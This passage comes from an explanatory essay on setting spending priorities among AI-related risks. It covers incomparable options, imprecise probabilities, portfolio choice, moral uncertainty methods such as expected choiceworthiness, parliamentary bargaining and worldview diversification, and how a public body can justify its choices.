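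This answer is much stronger for desserts than for AI risks. Nobody has special authority over how bad extinction would be for everyone else, and Chang accepts that people need more confidence when more is at stake. A complete ranking may therefore exist without anyone knowing it. But the official could not use an unknown ranking, and would have to decide as if the ranking had gaps.

*The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) proposed a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Two options can be *on a par*, meaning that the difference between them has a size but makes neither one better. According to *Hard Choices*, this can happen when options differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of overall value, as when two essays both deserve a B for very different reasons. The detention and safety programmes might be on a par. Extinction and one biased hiring program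 are not, because they are far too different in severity.

Parity differs from incomparability, where no overall comparison holds. Chang thinks a choice between incomparable options would be arbitrary, with no role for reason. People seem to use reason when they choose between careers or places to live, so she concludes that such choices are usually between options on a par.

Chang also defends parity with a chain of small changes. A programme that frees one detainee is clearly worse than the safety programme, so the two are comparable. If freeing one more person can never make a comparable pair incomparable, a programme that frees 10,000 must also be comparable with the safety programme. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this is probably a version of the paradox of the heap, in which adding a single grain never seems to turn a few grains of sand into a heap, even though adding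 enough grains does.

The paradox suggests a different explanation, which the philosopher John Broome defends. "Better" may be vague, like "bald". The detention programme is clearly worse than the safety programme if it frees one person and clearly better if it frees an enormous number. For numbers in between, there may be no fact about which is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

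Broome's argument for the vagueness view uses a "collapsing principle". Roughly, if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then B is better. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that the principle leads to a contradiction if there are any borderline cases, so it is either false or has nothing to apply to. But the vagueness view doesn't need the principle. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson 2017) defends the view by arguing that it explains most of what is puzzling about these choices. Chang objects that people could settle a merely vague question arbitrarily, so the choice would not be hard.

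The explanations have different consequences for ranking AI risks. If the official only lacks knowledge, one correct list exists. If "better" is vague, there are several legitimate lists, each based on a different way of making the word precise. If two options are on a par or incomparable, any list that ties them or puts one above the other is wrong. These problems can arise even for someone with a single settled moral view, and doubt about which moral theory is correct is a further problem.

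### What a ranking with gaps still settles

Uncertainty about the facts can leave some options unranked even when all of them are measured on one scale. A person with *imprecise probabilities* accepts a range of estimates and counts one option as better than another only if it does better on every estimate in that range. Suppose a ministry accepts any estimate of extinction risk from the sceptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%. It is comparing four programmes that cost the same, including the one described earlier that would remove a thousandth of the risk.

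| Programme | Lives saved if the risk is 0.12% | Lives saved if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Small safety programme (removes a thousandth of the risk) | 9,600 | 1.6 million |
| Large safety programme (removes two thousandths) | 19,200 | 3.2 million |
| Repairs to hospital software | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Checks on medical chatbots | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The large safety programme beats the small one even though their ranges overlap, because at any given level of risk it saves twice as many lives. The other three programmes all beat the chatbot checks. The hospital repairs neither beat nor lose to either safety programme, whether the repairs save 50,000 lives or 51,000. Imprecise probabilities therefore reproduce the pattern of the small-improvement argument without any conflict between values.

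Evidence can close such a gap. If the ministry could narrow the range to between 1% and 5%, even the small safety programme would save at least 80,000 lives and beat the hospital repairs. But if the range is so wide that it includes zero, neither safety programme beats an option that is sure to save one life. People who disagree about which estimates are admissible will therefore disagree about which options can be ranked.

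The ministry could close every gap by averaging the estimates, but it would have to choose which kind of average to use. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The small safety programme saves roughly 800,000 lives using the ordinary average and 124,000 using the geometric one. A rival programme that saves 500,000 lives would therefore rank below it with the ordinary average and above it with the geometric one.

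A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial ordering, and it can still rule out options. Sen distinguishes a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which no other option beats. None of the four programmes is best, but the large safety programme and the hospital repairs are maximal, so the ministry can reject the other two and choose between these. Sen uses the old story of the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two haystacks, even though either would have been better than starving. Similarly, either programme is better than leaving the money unspent.

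A series of choices needs more care. Suppose the ministry starts with a version of the hospital repairs that saves 51,000 lives, switches to the large safety programme, then switches to a version of the repairs that saves 50,000. Neither new plan was worse than the one it replaced, but the ministry has ended up with a worse plan than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

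On Chang's view, if two programmes are on a par, it is rational to choose either because neither is worse. If they are incomparable, neither is worse only because they cannot be compared, and Chang doubts that this can make a choice rational. The ministry would still have a good reason to reject the small safety programme and the chatbot checks, since it can name a better option than each.

### Choosing a set instead of a list

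A complete and correct ranking could still be a poor guide to spending. A ministry that splits its budget by marginal value funds several measures at once, and the benefit of each often depends on which others it funds. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compares two common recommendations. One is to choose the set of measures that reduces risk the most. The other is to score the measures and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out.

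Cox found that the recommendations conflict when the effects of the measures are uncertain but correlated. Each measure is scored separately, so the scores leave out whether two measures tend to succeed in the same circumstances. Cox criticises the scoring systems that organisations use for terrorism, environmental hazards and weaknesses in computer systems, and recommends choosing a portfolio of measures instead, as investors do with investments.

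Suppose an AI-assisted attack could happen in ten equally likely ways. Five begin with a break-in at an AI developer, and five begin with a product that anyone can use. The government has $20 million, which is enough for two of three measures that cost $10 million each.

| Measure | Developer attacks it would stop | Product attacks it would stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General testing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
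| Security at developers | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of products | 0 | 5 | 5 |

General testing ranks first by both risk reduction and risk reduction per dollar. If the government funds it with either of the other measures, the pair stops eight of the ten attacks, but security and monitoring together stop all ten. The best pair leaves out the top-ranked measure because testing mostly stops attacks that the others would have stopped anyway, while security and monitoring each stop the attacks the other misses.

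Ranking the measures again after each purchase doesn't help. Once the government has paid for general testing, each of the others adds only two attacks to the total. No single list can be correct for both budgets, because the government should buy general testing with $10 million but not with $20 million.

If humanity has to survive several independent risks, the value of reducing one also depends on the others. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%), so the five-point improvement is worth more than the forty-point one. In general, adding a point to the chance of surviving one catastrophe raises the overall chance in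 proportion to the chance of surviving all the others. A point is therefore worth most when it goes to the catastrophe that humanity is least likely to survive.

This interaction is small unless the risks are very high. On Ord's figures, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe over the next century is 90% for AI and 97% for engineered pandemics. Taking one percentage point off the AI risk raises the chance of avoiding both by 0.97 points, and taking one point off the pandemic risk raises it by 0.90 points. Errors in estimating what the money would achieve could easily be larger than this difference.

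Elga and colleagues also tested whether people allocate money well in such cases. Across their experiments, 2,072 American adults divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. They generally spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Telling some participants by what factor the full budget would multiply each chance of survival did not improve their choices. The participants were members of the public, and officials might do better. Elga and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may choose better by comparing complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, than by comparing measures one by one.

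Ranked lists work well when the measures being ranked do not interact. Cox (2012) simulated choices among such measures in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*. Ranking them by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98% to 100% of the largest possible reduction, except when the budget could pay for very few measures. Simple formulas that ignore cost, such as probability times impact, sometimes achieved only 60%. A foundation choosing among many small, unrelated grants can therefore safely use a list, as long as it ranks the grants by risk reduction per unit of cost rather than ranking the dangers by size.

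A ranking of dangers by size can still reveal questionable spending. Hammitt, in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the threats under its authority with the staff, money and attention it gave them. The agency found that its resources had followed public perceptions instead of going mainly to the risks its staff considered largest. This gave it a reason to check for waste, though it didn't prove any, because some large risks may be very hard to reduce. A ministry for AI could likewise use a ranking to decide which programmes to investigate before it compares whole budgets.

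## Setting priorities when the right moral view is uncertain

Comparing whole budgets still requires a moral view about what makes one budget better than another. Even an official with all the evidence may not know whether future generations count as much as people alive now, and she has to divide the money anyway.

Suppose she has 10% *credence* in a future-focused view, meaning she assigns a 10% probability to its being right, and 90% credence in a present-focused view. On the future-focused view, spending the whole budget on extinction risk is worth 1,000,000 units, and spending it on present harm is worth 1. On the present-focused view, the same two choices are worth 1 and 10. On both views, spending half the budget on either cause does half as much good.

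If the official follows the view she thinks most likely and gives everything to present harm, she ignores how much is at stake, and her choice depends on how she counts views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If utilitarianism is divided into ten versions with 9% each, egoism becomes the most likely view. The official could likewise move her whole budget to extinction risk just by noticing that her present-focused view has ten slightly different versions.

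### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue in *Moral Uncertainty* that people should treat doubt about morality as they treat doubt about facts. An option's *choiceworthiness* on a moral view is how strong the reasons are for choosing it, according to that view. A decision-maker multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each view by her credence in that view, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

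| | Future-focused view (10%) | Present-focused view (90%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,000.9 |
| Present harm | 1 | 10 | 9.1 |

Everything goes to extinction risk. The present-focused view has no effect on the decision, and it would have none even if her credence in the future-focused view were only one in 100,000. Diminishing returns would hardly change this. With the logarithmic curves used earlier to divide a budget, present harm would get about $9,100 out of $100 million.

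The case for this method is that moral and factual doubt can be hard to tell apart. In one of the book's examples, Sophie is unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a factual question, or about which experiences matter, a moral one. It would be odd if she had to work out which kind of doubt she has before deciding what to eat. Someone who is unsure whether to count digital minds is in much the same position.

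### Comparing units across views

The table assumes that a unit means the same on both views, but each view determines only how its own scores compare with each other. If the official multiplies both present-focused scores by a million, present harm still scores ten times as high as extinction risk on that view. But the totals become 1 million for extinction risk and about 9 million for present harm, so everything goes to present harm.

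The official needs something on which her two views agree, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think this is often available. For example, two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whether future people count can agree about the value of helping someone alive today. If the official's two views agree about the value of present-harm work, extinction-risk work ranks higher by even more than in the table, but if they agree about the value of extinction-risk work, present-harm work ranks higher by about nine to one.

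When it is unclear which comparison is right, the three philosophers suggest dividing credence between them. This doesn't settle the official's case. If she gives each comparison half her credence, extinction risk comes first when she keeps the present-focused scores fixed and rescales the others, but present harm comes first when she keeps the future-focused scores fixed. She would need a reason to trust one set of numbers more than the other.

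For views with no common scale, the book recommends *variance voting*, which rescales each view's scores so that every view has the same spread. With only these two options, the better option under each view scores +1 and the other −1. Extinction risk gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and present harm gets +0.8, so the option favoured by the more likely view wins. The result could differ if the official measured the spread over many decisions, because this one might be unusually important under the future-focused view.

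Where views do share a scale, the philosophers accept that the one with larger stakes will often dominate. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any decision about the test, and nobody would have concluded that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to shrink a view's numbers merely because they are large. But the physicists could check Teller's idea, and the official has no comparable way to move her 10% to zero or 100%.

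### Fanaticism

*Fanaticism* occurs when small probabilities of vast value dominate a decision. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* illustrates this with a donor who can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on speculative physics research, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. A donor who maximises expected value would fund the research even if that chance were one in 10¹⁰⁰.

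The official's 10% is not a tiny probability, and neither are many estimates of extinction risk, but the chance that a particular donation prevents extinction may be tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, that chance is one in a trillion for $100 and one in 100,000 for $1 billion, which is close to Chevalier's estimate for American asteroid defence. The charge of fanaticism is therefore more serious against a small donor's reasoning than against a government's.

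The best argument for accepting fanaticism is that every way of avoiding it has serious drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life, and dies that night.

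A theory of value can treat this story in one of three ways. A *reckless* theory implies that even the last gamble is worth taking. A *timid* theory implies that, at some point, a slightly greater risk is not worth taking however large the gain. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The usual way to justify timidity is to put a ceiling on how much value counts. Whether a gamble on future lives is worthwhile could then depend on how much value the world has already had, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Another approach is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then a tiny change in a probability can reverse a decision. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines arguments of this kind, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about Egypt against Russell's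 objections.

The main argument against fanaticism is that it seems absurd to let someone die for a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. This is a reason to distrust the intuition, but it doesn't show that the gamble is right. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) suggests that formal decision theory stops working when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. A dying person could refuse the devil's offer on that basis, but the official would still have to decide at what point the theory stops working.

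Being nearly sure that fanaticism is wrong isn't enough to avoid it either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who handles uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility must be reckless if they have any credence at all in a reckless theory.

Fanaticism can also put preventing present harm first. Suppose the official has 1% credence in a view on which violating a living person's rights is infinitely wrong. Any budget that violated those rights would have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, however many future lives it saved. If she also has some credence in a view on which the same budget is infinitely right, the total is undefined, and she gets no recommendation from the method. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that infinite values cause the same trouble for decisions under uncertainty about facts, where nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution. They are right,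 but this weakens their case for copying the standard method for those decisions.

### A parliament of moral views

A different approach keeps each view's influence in proportion to the official's credence in it. Bostrom (2009) sketched a "parliamentary model", which Newberry and Ord developed. The official imagines a parliament of 100 delegates, 10 for the future-focused view and 90 for the present-focused one. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. While negotiating, however, they believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives the larger group a reason to bargain with the smaller one.

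If the budget has to go entirely to one cause and the delegates have nothing else to trade, present harm wins by 90 votes to 10. If they can divide the budget, they might agree to give 10% to extinction risk. On each view, this split is as good as the lottery the delegates expect if returns are constant, and better if returns diminish.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution. For each view, the official works out how much better a budget is than that view's worst outcome. She raises each gain to the power of her credence in the view, and chooses the budget for which the product of the results is largest. If x is the share for extinction risk, the product is:

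(999,999x)^0.1 × (9(1 − x))^0.9

The numbers 999,999 and 9 scale every product by the same amount, so they don't affect which x is best. The product is largest at x = 0.1, which again gives extinction risk 10% of the budget. Replacing a million units with a trillion would not change that share. At least in this case, the method therefore avoids comparing units and prevents large numbers from dominating the result.

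The result depends on the fallback, which is what each view gets if bargaining fails. The calculation above uses each view's worst outcome as the fallback. If the fallback is instead an existing budget that spends everything on present harm, any change is worse according to the present-focused view, so there is no deal and extinction risk gets no funding. Moral views don't actually bargain, so no fact settles which fallback is correct.

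Bargaining is more useful when there are several decisions. Suppose the official must also decide on a rule requiring safety tests for the most capable models. On the future-focused view, the rule is worth 200,000 units, while on the present-focused view it is a loss of 0.5 because it takes up testers' time. If the delegates voted on the rule separately, it would lose by 90 to 10. But the future-focused delegates could give up their share of the money in return for the rule.

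| Package | Value on the future-focused view | Value on the present-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the money for extinction risk, no rule | 100,000.9 | 9.1 |
| All the money for present harm, and the rule | 200,001 | 9.5 |

The trade is better on both views, and the official can see this without comparing their units. On the future-focused view, it loses about 100,000 units of funding and gains a rule worth 200,000, and on the present-focused view, it loses 0.5 and gains 0.9.

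The drawback of bargaining between moral theories is that the result depends on how a person groups her decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. She can give $1 million to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people, and she can kill one person or let two die. If she takes the choices separately, under bargaining she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should give the money to extinction risk and let the two die, because each theory then determines the choice that matters more according to that theory. Considering every decision in her life at once would remove the inconsistency, but nobody can do that.

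Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also find a fault in their bargaining formula, which rates a 10% share for extinction risk no higher than a lottery with a 10% chance of giving it the entire budget. Most people who want to split their money would not be just as happy with the gamble. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they think its resistance to fanaticism might justify a different verdict. Newberry and Ord admit that their parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate votes, the same kind of circle that majority rule produced among criteria. They regard this as an almost unavoidable result of avoiding fanaticism.

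### Separate pools of money

Philanthropists already divide money among moral views. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars, appear to split their giving roughly in proportion to their credence in each view. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation they fund, calls its approach *worldview diversification*.

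In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) began with disagreements that evidence might never settle, such as how much a chicken matters compared with a person. Open Philanthropy gave three main reasons for spreading its money across worldviews. Under certain assumptions, doing so maximises expected value. People with different values might agree to it if they didn't know which of them would end up rich. And a foundation with staff in many fields can change direction more easily.

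In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy turned this into pools of capital, which it called buckets. *OpenPhil's Update on Cause Prioritization* quotes its definition of a worldview as a highly debatable set of beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview was "long-termist", which meant judging grants by their effect on civilisation's long-run prospects, and another was "near-termist" and "human-centric". Open Philanthropy also planned to set aside some money for practical purposes that none of the leading worldviews directly implied, and it expected to make many deep judgment calls.

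*Worldview Diversification*, the current statement from the funder Coefficient Giving, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The catastrophic-risk worldview covers any unlikely event that could cause extraordinary harm, so someone who cares only about people alive now could support it. The funder divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall and doesn't claim a precise formula. It recommends this approach for large sums, but thinks a small donor with a firm conviction can sensibly choose one area.

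If the official did the same with $100 million and followed her credences exactly, $10 million would go into a pool for extinction risk and $90 million into one for present harm. One objection is that this split is arbitrary, because nobody can check whether 10% is the right credence and a view without a pool gets no money. Coefficient Giving accepts that its four worldviews don't cover every moral view. None of them focuses on discrimination or workers' rights, so a project on biased hiring software would probably have to compete with malaria prevention on measurable gains in wellbeing.

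Fixed pools can also waste money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor, Jane, who has equal credence in a theory that favours creating more happy people and a theory that opposes creating anyone. If she gives half her savings to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Buying bed nets would have been better according to both theories. Similarly, a foundation could achieve nothing by paying one group to campaign for open model weights and another to campaign against them.

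Other gains are lost because of timing. Suppose the extinction-risk pool has $10 million this year but $15 million worth of excellent projects, while the last $5 million in the present-harm pool would do little before next year. A loan between the pools, repaid with interest, would help both by their own standards. Open Philanthropy proposed such deals in 2018, treating worldviews as agents that get more capital when they have outstanding opportunities. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, builds the same idea into a theory of moral uncertainty, in which each view's agent gets resources in proportion to the credence in that view and then bargains with the others. Deals can answer this objection to separate pools, but they don't determine how much credence each view should get.

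Coefficient Giving concedes that its approach won't maximise impact by any single standard, but accepts this because it sees no neutral scale for comparing worldviews. If MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord are right that some views do share a scale, the approach gives up more than it appears to. In the official's case, moving the $90 million to extinction risk would add about 900,000 units on the future-focused view and lose about eight on the present-focused view.

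### Whether a public body may use these methods

A donor can act on her own moral uncertainty, but a ministry spends the money of citizens who hold the competing views. According to *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, philosophers have mostly studied these two problems separately. Some ask how a person should act when she is uncertain about morality, while public reason liberals ask how a state can justify its power to people who reasonably disagree.

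Suppose 10% of citizens hold the future-focused view and 90% the present-focused one. If the ministry maximised expected choiceworthiness using those shares, the 10% would decide how the whole budget was spent, because their view assigns the largest values to outcomes. That might be the right moral decision, but an official would struggle to explain to the other 90% why their votes made no difference.

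The official's own credences may also differ from the public's. If she has 60% credence in a view that 10% of citizens hold, using the 60% means governing by private conviction, while using the 10% means treating popularity as if it were the probability of being right. Elections avoid this confusion because they determine who gets to decide, not which view is true, and citizens can later reverse the result.

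Proportional influence is easier to defend among citizens than among theories because, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord remark, one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. A minority that loses every vote on AI has a complaint, and a share of the budget or a trade like the one over the testing rule could answer it. But a group that makes up a tenth of the population isn't necessarily entitled to a tenth of every budget, since it may want something useless or unjust.

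Some parts of the imagined parliament don't work in a real one. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that real politicians would soon notice if the lottery they were bargaining over never took place. A regulator also can't trade away job applicants' legal rights, even for a safety measure that most citizens want. Only the legislature can change those rights, within constitutional limits.

Many of the people at risk can't vote, including unborn generations and foreign workers who filter violent material for an AI company. Citizens can vote with them in mind, but the people left out can't object if those citizens get their interests wrong. This is a reason to require officials to report the effects on non-voters, or to appoint someone to speak for them, but a much weaker reason to let officials replace the voters' judgment with their own.

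A ministry can still use all three methods to prepare a decision. It can publish which budget each view favours, how the answer changes with the credences, and which trades would be better on every view. Elected representatives can then choose the weights, and an agency can do the same analysis within the discretion they give it. Private funders face no such check, because the people their decisions affect can't vote them out of office. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that splitting by credence already affects millions of people, many of them young and poor.
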